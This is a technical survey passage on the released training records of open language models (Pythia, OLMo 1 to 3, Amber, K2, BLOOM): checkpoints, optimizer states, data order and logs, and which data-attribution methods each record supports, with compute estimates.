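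Researchers can also study how when an example appears in training affects what the model learns. Pythia Paths reports that EleutherAI's original study found no strong link between a sequence's position in the training order and whether the model memorized it. The README also lists *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, by Lesci and colleagues, among later studies of how training data determines behavior.

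Repeated text complicates attribution for the deduplicated models. Their dataset has 207 billion tokens, but training used about 300 billion, so each model processed roughly 45% of the text twice. An analyst has to find both occurrences of a repeated document before estimating its total effect.

Every-step TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley, SGD-influence and MAGIC need the weights from steps between checkpoints, so they require replaying part of the training run first. The 1B model is the best candidate because a replay can start from any of its 154 saved states. If Amber's training speed per GPU can be scaled to this model's size, replaying 1,000 steps would take about 34 hours on one A100. A 100-step window would take about 3.4 hours, and MAGIC would then need perhaps 10 to 17 hours for each test example.

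For models without usable intermediate optimizer states, step 0 is the only point where the optimizer averages are known exactly, because they are zero. Unrolling can therefore start there at every size with an intact step 0 checkpoint, but it is likely to be least reliable early in training. Starting later requires approximating the averages.

The closest published example of attribution with a replay is the check by Nishida and colleagues, who reran three intervals of the 70M model's training. EleutherAI's original study went further in one respect by changing the data. EleutherAI resumed training several deduplicated models with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones for the next 7% of the run, or 21% for one 1.4B model. Measures of gender bias fell, with little loss on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. This is direct evidence of the combined effect of many changed documents, but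 it does not provide a score for each one.

A new training run cannot always replace a replay. Researchers retrained the 160M model from scratch with seed 42 to get checkpoints every 50 steps, because the released ones were too far apart to show a brief early drop in performance on a grammatical task. They found the low point at step 2,850. This is useful evidence about models of this kind, but the released 160M model may have reached its low point at a different step.

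Some analyses are still not possible. The 2.8B retraining experiment did not exactly reproduce the published weights. Pythia Paths argues that even a full training state is not proven sufficient until replaying one step from it matches the original result. Nobody appears to have published such a match for Pythia.

Current methods also can't reliably unroll a whole run. Replaying the 12B model once would take about 57,000 A100-hours at Amber's speed, adjusted for size, not counting the attribution itself. Smaller models take far less compute, but the numerical failures that Lee and colleagues found over full runs would probably still make the scores useless.

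For the 2.8B model labeled as deduplicated, more computing power would not be enough until EleutherAI establishes which dataset and order it used.

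## What OLMo released, from the first models to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released three main generations of OLMo models with their data and training code. In a slide deck, Ai2 researcher Heineman (2026) explains "fully open" as weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, code to reproduce the model, and documentation. The list doesn't include optimizer states or data order, so an analyst has to check each generation for them.

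Ai2 publishes many checkpoints in two formats. The Hugging Face copies contain weights for running the model, while the native files are in the format that Ai2's training code writes and can resume from.

| Record | First OLMo models (2024) | OLMo 2 (2024–2025) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights checkpoints | More than 500 per model, with a few lost | About every 1,000 steps for the 7B model, far fewer early in the 1B run | All three training stages |
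| Native files | Deleted for the 7B model, partly restored by March 2025 | Links for both training stages | At least one step of the 7B model's last stage |
| Optimizer states | In the native files | Probably in the native files, but unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Schedule and settings | Configuration files | A configuration file for each run | Official training scripts |
| Logs | Public soon after launch | Public | Public |
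| Data order | Downloadable order files | Data, seed and code | Probably data, seed and code |

### The first generation

The first models have the most convenient record of data order. The README in Ai2's *Open Language Model (OLMo)* explains how to recover the exact tokens in any batch. The user downloads the training data, edits the configuration file to point to it, and gets the order file from a table of models. This file lists the data order, so nobody has to reproduce the original shuffle. The README's example covers only the first epoch of OLMo-7B, so an analyst should check which epoch a batch belongs to.

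Ai2 released the full training logs slightly after its launch post, which described them as "coming soon". The log in Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024), for a sister model of the 7B, dates from 6 February 2024 and includes the configuration, a code commit and a Python version. But a script for combining several logs produced it, so the commit and Python version may describe the machine that merged the logs, not the one that trained the model.

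The log in Ai2's *OLMo 1.7 7B anneal* covers a final training stage of 50 billion tokens for the updated 7B model of April 2024, also called OLMo 1.7. It records the starting checkpoint as step 477,000. The run's name contains "resume_optimizer", which suggests that the run kept its optimizer averages from the previous stage. The checkpoint's address is in Ai2's own cloud storage, so an outsider would need a public copy of the same state.

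According to the model card in Ai2's *OLMo 7B*, a few weight checkpoints "were lost due to an error". For the April model, Ai2's *OLMo 7B 0424 hf* points to a file that lists the available checkpoints. An analyst can compare this list with the checkpoints that actually download.

### The deleted optimizer states

In February 2025, a user who wanted to continue training the original OLMo-7B from its early checkpoints reported in *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)* (rahuln, 2025) that the weights and optimizer states were no longer at the paths listed in an older README. An Ai2 staff member replied two days later that the files had been "deleted by mistake" and were being restored.

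On 2 March, 17 days after the first message, the staff member announced that the first five checkpoints were back. The user then noticed that Ai2's list began at step 5,000 and asked for earlier ones. On 4 March the staff member promised to upload them by the end of the week. The thread ends with the issue still open and no confirmation that the earlier checkpoints or the remaining states were uploaded.

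Based on this record, an analyst can therefore count on only the five restored checkpoints. A published list of files is weak evidence that the files still exist, and there is no sign in the thread that Ai2 knew about the loss before the user asked. Ai2 evidently had another copy, but an outsider may not find one. At 12 bytes per weight, a full state for a 7B model takes about 84 GB, so 500 of them would take 42 TB.

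Researchers can protect a study by downloading the states they need at the start and recording their checksums. A developer could protect everyone's studies by keeping a small selection of full states with a second host and testing the links from time to time.

### OLMo 2 and its two training stages

The README in Ai2's *OLMo* repository has the fullest inventory of OLMo 2, with links to the data, configurations, logs and checkpoints for the 1B, 7B and 13B models. Ai2 first trained each model on trillions of tokens of mostly web text, then made several copies and trained each copy on a smaller, higher-quality dataset with a different seed or amount of data.

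| Model | First-stage steps | Tokens per batch | Second-stage runs | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,907,359 | 2.1 million | 50 billion tokens each, seeds 42069, 666 and 42 | End of the seed 42 run |
| 7B | 928,646 | 4.2 million | 50 billion tokens each, seeds 42, 42069 and 666 | Average of the three |
| 13B | 596,057 | 8.4 million | 100 billion tokens each, seeds 1110, 2662 and 6209, plus 300 billion with seed 2662 | Average of the four |

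The batch sizes in the table are each model's token count divided by its number of steps. The README's step count for the 13B model's 300-billion-token run is probably wrong, because it is the same 11,931 steps given for the model's 100-billion-token runs. At 8.4 million tokens per batch, the longer run would need about 35,800 steps. An analyst who used the README's figure in SOURCE would treat that run as a third of its length.

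In the README, Ai2 promises checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps". In *Stage clarifications*, a discussion of the 7B model, Neelectric listed extra checkpoints at steps such as 150 and 850, and seven missing ones, including steps 100,000 and 174,000. Ai2 replied that it had no strict 1,000-step rule. Occasional gaps of 2,000 steps hardly matter for checkpoint TracIn, but they double the number of steps a replay may have to cover.

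The gaps are much larger at the start of the 1B run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports only six checkpoints before step 30,000, where 1,000-step spacing would give 30. Pythia, which used the same number of tokens per batch, has much denser early checkpoints.

Ai2 later filled this gap with a second run, released as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. According to the model card, the run started from the official step 0 weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. Ai2 warns in the card that the checkpoints "aren't identical to the original run" because training is not deterministic. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat them as part of the official trajectory.

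The rerun also lets anyone measure how far the two runs drifted apart, because both have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The card cites only nondeterminism as the cause of the drift, which implies that the data order was the same. If so, the comparison would measure how closely the original developer can replay its own run, which the Pythia experiments could not establish.

It is less clear whether the OLMo 2 native files include optimizer states. In its instructions for the 32B model, Ai2 gives the address of a native checkpoint to use with a script that continues training. This suggests that the checkpoint includes optimizer states, but such a script can also start from weights alone. File size can help distinguish the two cases, because 32 billion 32-bit weights should take about 128 GB alone and about 384 GB with the optimizer averages.

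Replaying these runs also requires the training code originally used for each. Ai2 trained the 32B model with OLMo-core and the smaller models with the older OLMo code, which it no longer maintains.

### Checkpoints that do not match their labels

Yahia and colleagues evaluated hundreds of OLMo 2 checkpoints to study how social bias develops, and found several faults along the way:

- The main 13B file is identical to the files labeled as step 223,000 of the first stage and step 4,000 of a second-stage run.
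- The 13B files for steps 4,000, 6,000 and 11,000 perform like an untrained model, although the checkpoints around them do not.
- The main 1B file differs from the last checkpoint of the seed 42 run, which Ai2 names as its source.

The first fault would put the same weights at three points in the model's history. Perhaps the main file is correct and someone also uploaded it under two wrong labels. An analyst could test this by averaging the final weights of the four second-stage runs and comparing the result with the main file. Until this is tested, anyone using SOURCE or TracIn should leave out both suspect checkpoints, along with the three that seem untrained.

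Yahia and colleagues suspect that the 1B discrepancy contributes to a difference in performance at the start of later training, which would mean that the weights themselves differ. The discrepancy could also be harmless, since files can differ when they store the same weights in different formats. Someone attributing the 1B model's behavior should use the last checkpoint of the seed 42 run as the end point, because that checkpoint has a documented trajectory.

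### Attribution for an averaged model

Ai2 made the final 7B and 13B models by averaging the weights of several runs, a technique called model souping, so no single sequence of training steps produced the released weights.

Call the second-stage runs branches. If branch $b$ ends at weights $\theta_T^{(b)}$ and there are $K$ branches, the released model is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{b=1}^{K} \theta_T^{(b)}.$$

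Suppose that removing an example would change the final weights of branch $b$ by $\delta^{(b)}$. The average would then change by the mean of these differences. Approximating the test loss with a straight line around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\ell(\bar\theta', z^{\text{val}}) - \ell(\bar\theta, z^{\text{val}}) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{b=1}^{K} \nabla \ell(\bar\theta, z^{\text{val}})^\top \delta^{(b)},$$

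where $\bar\theta'$ is the average without the example. To first order, an example's influence on the averaged model is therefore the average of its influences on the branches. The test gradient has to come from the averaged weights, whereas an ordinary score for one branch uses the gradient at that branch's own end.

We can see the difference in the one-weight model by treating its two data orders, A, B, C and C, B, A, as branches. For a new test example, (1, 4), the test gradient at the average weight of 2.025 is −1.975.

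| | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 1.6 | 2.45 | 2.025 |
| Final weight without A | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Change from removing A | −0.3 | +0.05 | −0.125 |
| Estimated change in test loss | 0.593 | −0.099 | 0.247 |

The actual change in the averaged model's loss is 0.255, close to the estimate. Using each branch's own test gradient would give an estimate of 0.321. An analyst with records for only the first branch would estimate 0.593, and one with records for only the second would conclude that A was harmful.

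Every branch's records matter even for a document from the first stage, because removing the document would change the weights from which all the branches start, and each branch would carry that change through its own batches. A method that unrolls training can work backwards through each branch separately, average the results where the branches start, and continue through the first stage once. For the 7B model, this means 35,793 second-stage steps instead of 11,931, which lengthens the full backward pass by only about 2.5%, so a missing branch is a bigger obstacle than the extra computation.

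SOURCE depends less on any one branch because it estimates an average over possible data orders. An analyst could reasonably use two 7B branches to approximate the third, since all three used the same data. This works less well for the 13B model because one of its branches trained on three times as much data as the others.

Methods that use only the final weights can run on the averaged model without changes. The measure by Nishida and colleagues needs more care because a branch never reaches the averaged weights. The contributions of the branch's examples would add up to the reduction in its distance from the average over the run, which is less than the full starting distance.

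### Olmo 3's records, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency". The base models were first pretrained on general text, then midtrained on selected data for skills such as mathematics and code, and finally trained on long documents.

| Stage | 7B model | 32B model | Data release |
|---|---|---|---|
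| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | Training mix and a pool of 9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, then merged | Training mix and a pool of 2 trillion tokens |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Training mix and a pool of 640 billion tokens |

The 7B weights are available for all three training stages. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an outside interpretability project, used 24 checkpoints drawn from all of them. Ai2 (2025) links to the official training scripts for both model sizes and gives the address of a native 7B checkpoint at step 11,921 of the last stage. Neither source confirms that the native files contain optimizer states, so their sizes are worth checking here too.

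The pools in Ai2's *Olmo 3 pre-training* collection contain text that Ai2 considered using, while the mixes contain the tokens that the models trained on. Ai2 also released smaller sample mixes for experiments that need less compute. An analyst has to choose the right dataset, because someone searching a pool could find a document that the models never trained on, or miss that Ai2 repeated a document in the mix, as it deliberately did with some higher-quality text.

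Analysts also need to check the learning-rate schedules against the logs. For the 7B model, Ai2 began with a cosine curve planned for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. If the stretch began at 2.5 trillion tokens, the learning rate at 4 trillion was about 0.000079, compared with 0.000056 under the original plan. An analyst who used the planned rate would underestimate the size of those updates by almost a third.

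The 32B model's learning rate followed a cosine schedule planned for 5.93 trillion tokens, but training stopped at 5.5 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues report a final learning rate of 0.0000621. A standard cosine curve with their other figures would give about 0.000067 at that point, so either one of the published numbers is imprecise or the schedule had a detail that this calculation leaves out. The learning rates in the training log should settle this.

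The hardware changed during the 32B run as well. Pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. To match the floating-point rounding, someone replaying the run would need to know where the GPU count changed.

Ai2 also averaged weights while making the 32B model, merging its two midtraining runs before the long-document stage. The averaging formula therefore applies in the middle of training. Any influence from pretraining reaches the final model through both midtraining runs, then the merged weights and the last stage. A merged model has no optimizer averages, so anyone replaying the run exactly also needs to know whether the last stage started with empty averages or took them from somewhere else.

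The long-document stage was a single run, but Ettinger and colleagues mention merges there too, which may have combined checkpoints from different points in the run. If the final weights were the average of three such checkpoints, an example used after the second would affect only the last one, and its influence on the final weights would be a third of its influence on that checkpoint.

The evidence about the final 7B model is weaker. Ai2's example command for chatting with it loads the single checkpoint at step 11,921, which suggests that Ai2 did not average checkpoints from the last stage. Comparing that checkpoint with the main release would be a better test.

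Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a later release, is the result of another 21 days of reinforcement learning on the original Think model. Both models have the same base-model records, but an analyst studying the 3.1 model's behavior would also have to account for the extra training.

### The dattri-LLM test on Olmo 3 7B

Liu and colleagues used the released Olmo 3 7B weights to test their dattri-LLM library inside OLMo-core's unmodified trainer. They trained the model for 16 AdamW steps on 512 short passages from Wikipedia. They repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and measured how well each attribution method's scores matched the changes in loss on 64 other passages.

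Each method had one B200 graphics processor (183 GB of memory), 256 GB of main memory and 1 TB of disk space. The time in the table is for scoring all 64 test passages.

| Method | Rank correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer in each sample | 0.633 | 170 seconds |
| AdamW-influence, 512 weights per layer in each sample | 0.437 | 73 seconds |
| EK-FAC influence functions, full version | 0.402 | 3,444 seconds |
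| TrackStar | 0.374 | 368 seconds |
| EK-FAC influence functions, compressed | 0.303 | 126 seconds |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | Out of GPU memory | |
| MAGIC | Out of GPU memory | |
| EK-FAC influence functions, Bergson's version | Out of GPU memory | |
| SOURCE | Out of disk space | |

The best method averages ten separate samples of weights, which together cover about 0.5% of a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. On the much smaller GPT-2, using all the weights instead of samples this size raised the correlation from 0.762 to 0.845. AdamW-influence may therefore do better than 0.633 on Olmo 3 with more memory.

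MAGIC and SOURCE could not run inside OLMo-core's trainer because Bergson uses its own trainer. Compatibility alone would not have been enough, because MAGIC ran out of GPU memory even on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, which did not use OLMo-core. SOURCE finished on that model but took nearly eight hours and reached a correlation of only 0.275.

The test shows that outsiders can capture gradients from Ai2's training code at this size. Because all 16 steps were new and used none of the original batches or optimizer states, it does not establish how accurately outsiders could attribute Olmo 3's pretraining.

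### What researchers can do with OLMo's records

The OLMo 2 1B model is the best starting point for studying a complete last stage of training. Its documented final checkpoint comes from a single run, and Banaei and colleagues have already reconstructed that run's batch order from the seed. The other two second-stage runs started from the same weights and used the same data in different orders, so an analyst can test whether a document's estimated effect depends on when it appeared.

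Checkpoint TracIn can run on all three generations, as can SOURCE with enough disk space and computing time. The averaged models require checkpoints from each branch. Faulty files make the 13B model a poor choice until Ai2 or someone else confirms which checkpoints are correct.

Unrolling a short window of training requires a full training state, which only the five restored checkpoints of the original OLMo-7B are confirmed to have. If the native Olmo 3 files also contain optimizer states, unrolling a 100-step window would be practical. Replaying the window would take about 15 GPU-hours at the 7,700 tokens per second per GPU that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7B model. MAGIC would then take perhaps 45 to 75 GPU-hours for each test example, and would need several GPUs because one does not have enough memory.

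Outsiders still cannot replay a run exactly, since Ai2's own rerun of the 1B model did not match the original. Unrolling a whole run is no more practical for OLMo than for Pythia, because one pass through Olmo 3 7B's pretraining would take about 214,000 GPU-hours before any attribution began.

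## What Amber and BLOOM released

The LLM360 project published 360 checkpoints of Amber and the corresponding training data, but no optimizer states. The BigScience collaboration, by contrast, published full training states for BLOOM, but only from late in training, and part of the training data is unavailable.

### Amber's records

LLM360 started in 2023 with backing from the companies Petuum and Cerebras and from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The table combines details from LLM360's current model card, *Amber*, and the Amber paper by Liu and colleagues.

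| Record | What LLM360 published |
|---|---|
| Weights checkpoints | 360, one for each chunk of training data |
| Optimizer states | None |
| Learning-rate schedule | 2,000 steps of warmup to 0.0003, then a cosine curve down to 0.00003 |
| Other settings | $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, weight decay 0.1, gradient clipping at 1.0, 2,240 sequences per batch |
| Data | 360 files of tokenized text, with a source label on each sequence |
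| Code and logs | Data processing and training code, and logs that include the loss and gradient norm |

The source labels let an analyst directly compare the influence of different sources, such as arXiv papers and web pages. Pythia's tokenized files have no such labels.

The team confirmed in *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a discussion on the model's page, that the checkpoints are evenly spaced, which puts them about 762 steps apart. The final checkpoint is number 359, so `ckpt_000` probably comes from the end of the first chunk. If so, the release doesn't include the starting weights, and replaying training from the beginning would require the seed and the initialization code.

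### Optimizer states that were never saved

LLM360's documents are inconsistent about whether it saved the optimizer states. In the launch post, LLM360 (2023) listed them among the records "collected regularly" during training. Liu and colleagues tick the optimizer column for Amber in a table of open models and mention optimizer states again in their conclusion. But in a passage on problems during training, they write that they "did not manage to save the optimizer states".

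The files support that admission. In LLM360's Amber repository, the branch for checkpoint 357 has six weight files that total about 27 GB, or four bytes per weight. The two optimizer averages would add another 54 GB, but the branch has no other large files.

The omission also changed the run, because AdamW started again with empty averages whenever training resumed from a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the loss becoming NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) on four of the 360 chunks.

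The resets help attribution because the averages were zero at each restart. To continue the run from there, an analyst needs only the weights checkpoint, the position in the schedule and data, and any random-generator state. The restarts should be visible in the training logs, and there were probably several, since four chunks failed. Nobody appears to have tried a replay from one of these points.

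Linear estimates work badly on AdamW's first updates after a restart, so an analyst could replay about 100 steps until the running averages settle, then begin the attribution window. Analysts also need to know where the restarts happened when they study other windows, because rebuilding the averages by training up to a checkpoint gives the wrong values if the original run reset them there.

The precision of the checkpoints also varies. Early in the run, the code saved 16-bit (bf16) copies of weights that training kept in 32 bits. File size may not identify these copies, because someone could have converted them to 32 bits before uploading. A better test is whether the last 16 bits of every weight are zero. If training resumed from one of these copies, the steps that followed started from the rounded weights.

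The final checkpoint seems to have the same limitation. Its weights on the main branch take up only 13.5 GB in LLM360's *Amber* file list, or two bytes per weight. If the format is bf16, rounding can shift a weight near 0.02 by up to 0.00006, twice the final learning rate. This error hardly affects a gradient computed at the final weights, but it could hide the effect of the last few updates.

### How finely Amber's data order is documented

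The team promised a "per-step data sequence" for each checkpoint in the launch post, but the published files establish less. The team explained in the discussion thread that each data file corresponds to one checkpoint, which gives the order of the files but not necessarily the order of the batches within each file.

Liu and colleagues report that they shuffled the whole corpus before dividing it into chunks. But the published data begins with a run of arXiv papers, and its first 5 GB contain only three of the seven sources. If the order were random, all seven would normally appear within a few hundred sequences, so the sequences in a file seem to be grouped by source.

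The training code may have shuffled each chunk as it loaded it. If it didn't, the model trained on one source after another within every chunk, and the training loss should show a pattern that repeats every 762 steps, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. An analyst can find out which happened by checking the public logs for this pattern. If the code did shuffle, recovering the batches requires its seed and shuffling method, and possibly the number of graphics processors. LLM360 has published the training code, so an analyst may be able to rebuild the order and test it by replaying training from a restart to the next checkpoint.

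Because of the four failed chunks, even the order of the files doesn't fully match the order of training. The team skipped each one and tried it again later in training, but the failures recurred. To complete the learning-rate schedule, they ended the run by repeating the first four chunks. Amber therefore never learned from about 14 billion tokens of its corpus and trained on about another 14 billion twice.

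It is unclear whether the file numbers reflect this. If LLM360 renumbered the files to follow the actual run, the last four should contain the same text as the first four. If all 360 files are different, the set includes the skipped chunks, and a checkpoint's number may be up to four places away from the number of its data file. Comparing the files is simple and should come before any attempt to match text to checkpoints.

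The model trained on the repeated chunks during roughly the first 3,000 steps and again at the end, when the learning rate was near its minimum. Researchers could also use these chunks to compare how the same documents affected the model early and late in the run.

### What researchers can do with Amber

Checkpoint TracIn and SOURCE can both run on Amber as released, although SOURCE would have to ignore or estimate AdamW's scaling of each weight. Disk space may be a problem, since SOURCE used up 1 TB on the similarly sized Olmo 3 7B, and downloading all of Amber's checkpoints would take up to 9.7 TB.

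The scaling factors can probably be estimated without a replay. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the second average mostly reflects the last 20 or so batches. An analyst could load a checkpoint, compute the gradients of 20 full batches from the matching chunk, and average their squares. At Amber's training speed, this would take about 10 hours on one A100. The batches need to be full size because smaller ones have noisier gradients, which makes the squares larger. The analyst would also have to apply the same clipping as the original run, and the estimate would be wrong just after a restart.

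Nishida and colleagues measure how far each example moved the model toward its final weights. Their method would also work on Amber once the match between files and checkpoints is certain, because it needs only chunk-level order. The intervals between Amber's checkpoints would be slightly shorter than Pythia's.

Liu and colleagues used Amber's chunk-level order to study memorization. They sampled 1,000 sequences from each chunk, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each sequence, and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Amber reproduced all 32 for more than 1% of the sequences. Each checkpoint reproduced the most recent chunks much better than earlier ones. Memorization of a given chunk dropped a little with further training and then rose again. The study shows when Amber memorized text, but not which later documents weakened or restored that memorization.

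Answering that would take unrolling, which requires replaying training with the exact batches. No one can run every-step TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley, SGD-influence or MAGIC until someone recovers the data order within chunks.

### LLM360's later models

LLM360 kept publishing ordered data but released fewer checkpoints of its next large model. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes K2-65B, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in two stages. The team saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage but had uploaded only 120 of them when the paper was written, because each takes more than 100 GB. Another 20 come from the second stage. The data is again in chunks that correspond to checkpoints, and the list of released records does not include optimizer states.

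Releasing every third K2 checkpoint leaves gaps of about 11 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for Amber. However, LLM360's model card, *K2*, links to ten consecutive checkpoints from the end of the first stage, numbered 351 to 360, which is inconsistent with releasing only every third one. LLM360 may have uploaded more since the paper, so an analyst should list the available branches before planning a study.

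The records of K2-65B are better in one respect, because they document the run's failures. The loss jumped seriously twice, and each time the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. It also let the failing runs continue for a few steps and released those checkpoints separately, with a log of the incidents. These checkpoints are useful for studying what sets off a jump, but including them in TracIn or SOURCE would be a mistake because they are not part of the path to the final model.

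The group behind these models is now MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). *K2-V2* (Liu, 2025) promises the "full training history and data composition" and the complete training data for a model from December 2025.

IFM's latest family, K2 Horizon, has six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion weights. When it came out on 3 September 2026, IFM had released only the final weights of the largest model. According to the card *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released", and *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* includes the same promise for a smaller model. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon* that the training data was still missing. The technology site tbreak reported that IFM was offering "data-construction recipes or training data". The "or" matters for attribution because a recipe lets people make similar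 data but not look up what the model trained on.

By mid-November the announcement was more complete. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, lists intermediate checkpoints from every stage, the pretraining data, logs and all the code, all described as available. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so analysts could use them to compare model sizes, as with Pythia. The list does not include optimizer states or batch order. Given what happened with Amber, analysts should check the repositories before relying on the list.

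### BLOOM's checkpoints

Hundreds of researchers designed and built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, according to *BLOOM* (2024). BigScience also trained smaller versions, and the records differ by size.

| Model | Steps | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 176B | Every 5,000 from 5,000 to 90,000, then 91,000, 92,000 and 93,000 | Weights |
| 176B | 95,000 | Full training state |
| 7B1 (7.1 billion weights) | 325,750 and 337,500 | Optimizer states, with almost no documentation |
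| 1B1 (1.1 billion weights) | 1,000, 10,000, then every 100,000 up to 600,000 | Weights |

The steps for the 176B weights come from BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), and those for the 1B1 model come from BigScience's card for that repository. Twenty-one checkpoints are plenty for SOURCE. But a gap of 5,000 steps is more than 5% of the run, and the list includes no checkpoints from before step 5,000, when the weights were probably changing fastest.

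The smaller BLOOM models need checking. On BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate* page, the user TingchenFu suggested that something was wrong with the checkpoints for steps 500,000 and 600,000. In a discussion titled *Missing the optimizer states?*, the user wanicca reported finding only model files in one of the optimizer repositories. BigScience replied that it thought the optimizer states were inside one of those files. Anyone can test this by opening the file or by checking whether its size is closer to 14 bytes per weight than to 2.

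BigScience's *bloom-7b1-optimizer-states* has a README of only 50 bytes, so the same test is worthwhile there.

### The ROOTS corpus and BLOOM's batches

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a multilingual corpus it assembled from many sources. It has published a large part of the corpus, but not all of it, as separate datasets that users can download after agreeing to its conditions.

An analyst can still use influence functions or checkpoint TracIn to score the available documents, but the most influential document may be among the missing ones. SOURCE and EK-FAC also estimate the curvature from a sample of the training data, and a sample that lacks some of the sources could distort that estimate.

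The missing text is a much more serious problem for data order. BLOOM's training code is from the Megatron family, so missing documents would shift the sequence boundaries, and the original seed would no longer reproduce the original batches. To recover those batches, researchers would need BigScience to publish the index files from the run, and even then they could identify only the sequences whose text is public.

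A table in Liu and colleagues' Amber paper lists BLOOM as having both available data and a reproducible order. This is weak evidence, because the same table lists optimizer states for Amber that never existed, and it also counts data as available if there are scripts to rebuild the dataset. Analysts should treat BLOOM's batch order as unknown until someone rebuilds it and tests it against the released weights.

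The published token counts for BLOOM also differ. BigScience (2022) gives 398 billion tokens for 95,000 steps, which is exactly what 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step would produce. Liu and colleagues list 340 billion. If 340 billion is the size of the dataset, BLOOM trained on some text twice, and its last batches would be repeats. But BigScience may have simply multiplied steps by batch size to get 398 billion, in which case smaller batches early in the run could also explain the difference.

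### What one late state can show

Researchers cannot replay the last training steps from the 176B state, because the same model card identifies the released BLOOM as step 95,000, and training ended there.

It does allow a very short step backwards, which weights alone would not. If the optimizer used the form of AdamW given earlier, rearranging the last update gives the weights just before it:

$$\theta_{T-1} = \frac{1}{1 - \eta_{T-1}\lambda} \left( \theta_T + \eta_{T-1}\, \frac{\hat m_{T-1}}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_{T-1}}} \right).$$

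Everything on the right is in the saved state or the settings. With the last batch as well, an analyst could estimate how each of its sequences affected the final update. To go back further, the analyst would compute that batch's gradient $g_{T-1}$ and remove it from the running average:

$$m_{T-2} = \frac{m_{T-1} - (1-\beta_1)\, g_{T-1}}{\beta_1}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, each division enlarges any error in the average by 11%, which compounds to roughly a factor of three over ten steps and 38,000 over a hundred. At best, the method might work for the last few steps.

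The saved averages could also test a proposed batch order. The first average mostly reflects the last ten batches. An analyst could compute gradients for the last ten batches in the proposed order at the final weights, combine them in AdamW's proportions, and compare the result with the saved average. The true batches should match it better than other batches from the same corpus. For the 176B model, this would take about 120 A100-hours at Amber's speed, adjusted for size. The test would need much less compute than a replay, but it could check only the end of the order.

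The 7B1 model is better suited to a replay because its two states are 11,750 steps apart. If it trained on about as much text as the 176B model, replaying 100 steps from step 325,750 would take about 13 A100-hours, and replaying all 11,750 would take about 1,500. Comparing the result of the full replay with the later state, at step 337,500, would measure how far the replay had drifted. But a replay also needs the missing batches.

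The table summarizes what an analyst can run on the two main models.

| Method | Amber | BLOOM 176B |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions | Runs as released | Runs on the public part of ROOTS |
| TrackStar | Runs without optimizer scaling | Runs on the public part of ROOTS, with optimizer scaling |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | Runs as released | Runs on the public part of ROOTS |
| SOURCE | Runs, with optimizer scaling missing or estimated | Runs with the learning-rate schedule, but on partial data |
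| Movement toward the final weights | Runs once the data files are matched to checkpoints | Ruled out without the data order |
| Every-step TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley, SGD-influence | Need a replay and the order within chunks | Ruled out without the batches |
| MAGIC over a short window | Needs a replay, ideally from a restart | Ruled out without the batches and an earlier full state |

"Runs" here refers only to the records. The full state of BLOOM 176B would fill the memory of more than 30 A100s with 80 GB each, so even the simpler methods require a large cluster.

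Even without knowing the batch order, an analyst could use the 7B1 states to test the proposed estimate of Amber's missing scaling factors, since the two models are about the same size. The analyst would load the 7B1 weights at step 325,750, estimate the second average from the gradients of public ROOTS text, and compare it with the saved one. Comparing the two saved states would also show how much the scaling changes over 11,750 steps, and therefore how risky it is to use a model's final averages at its earlier checkpoints.
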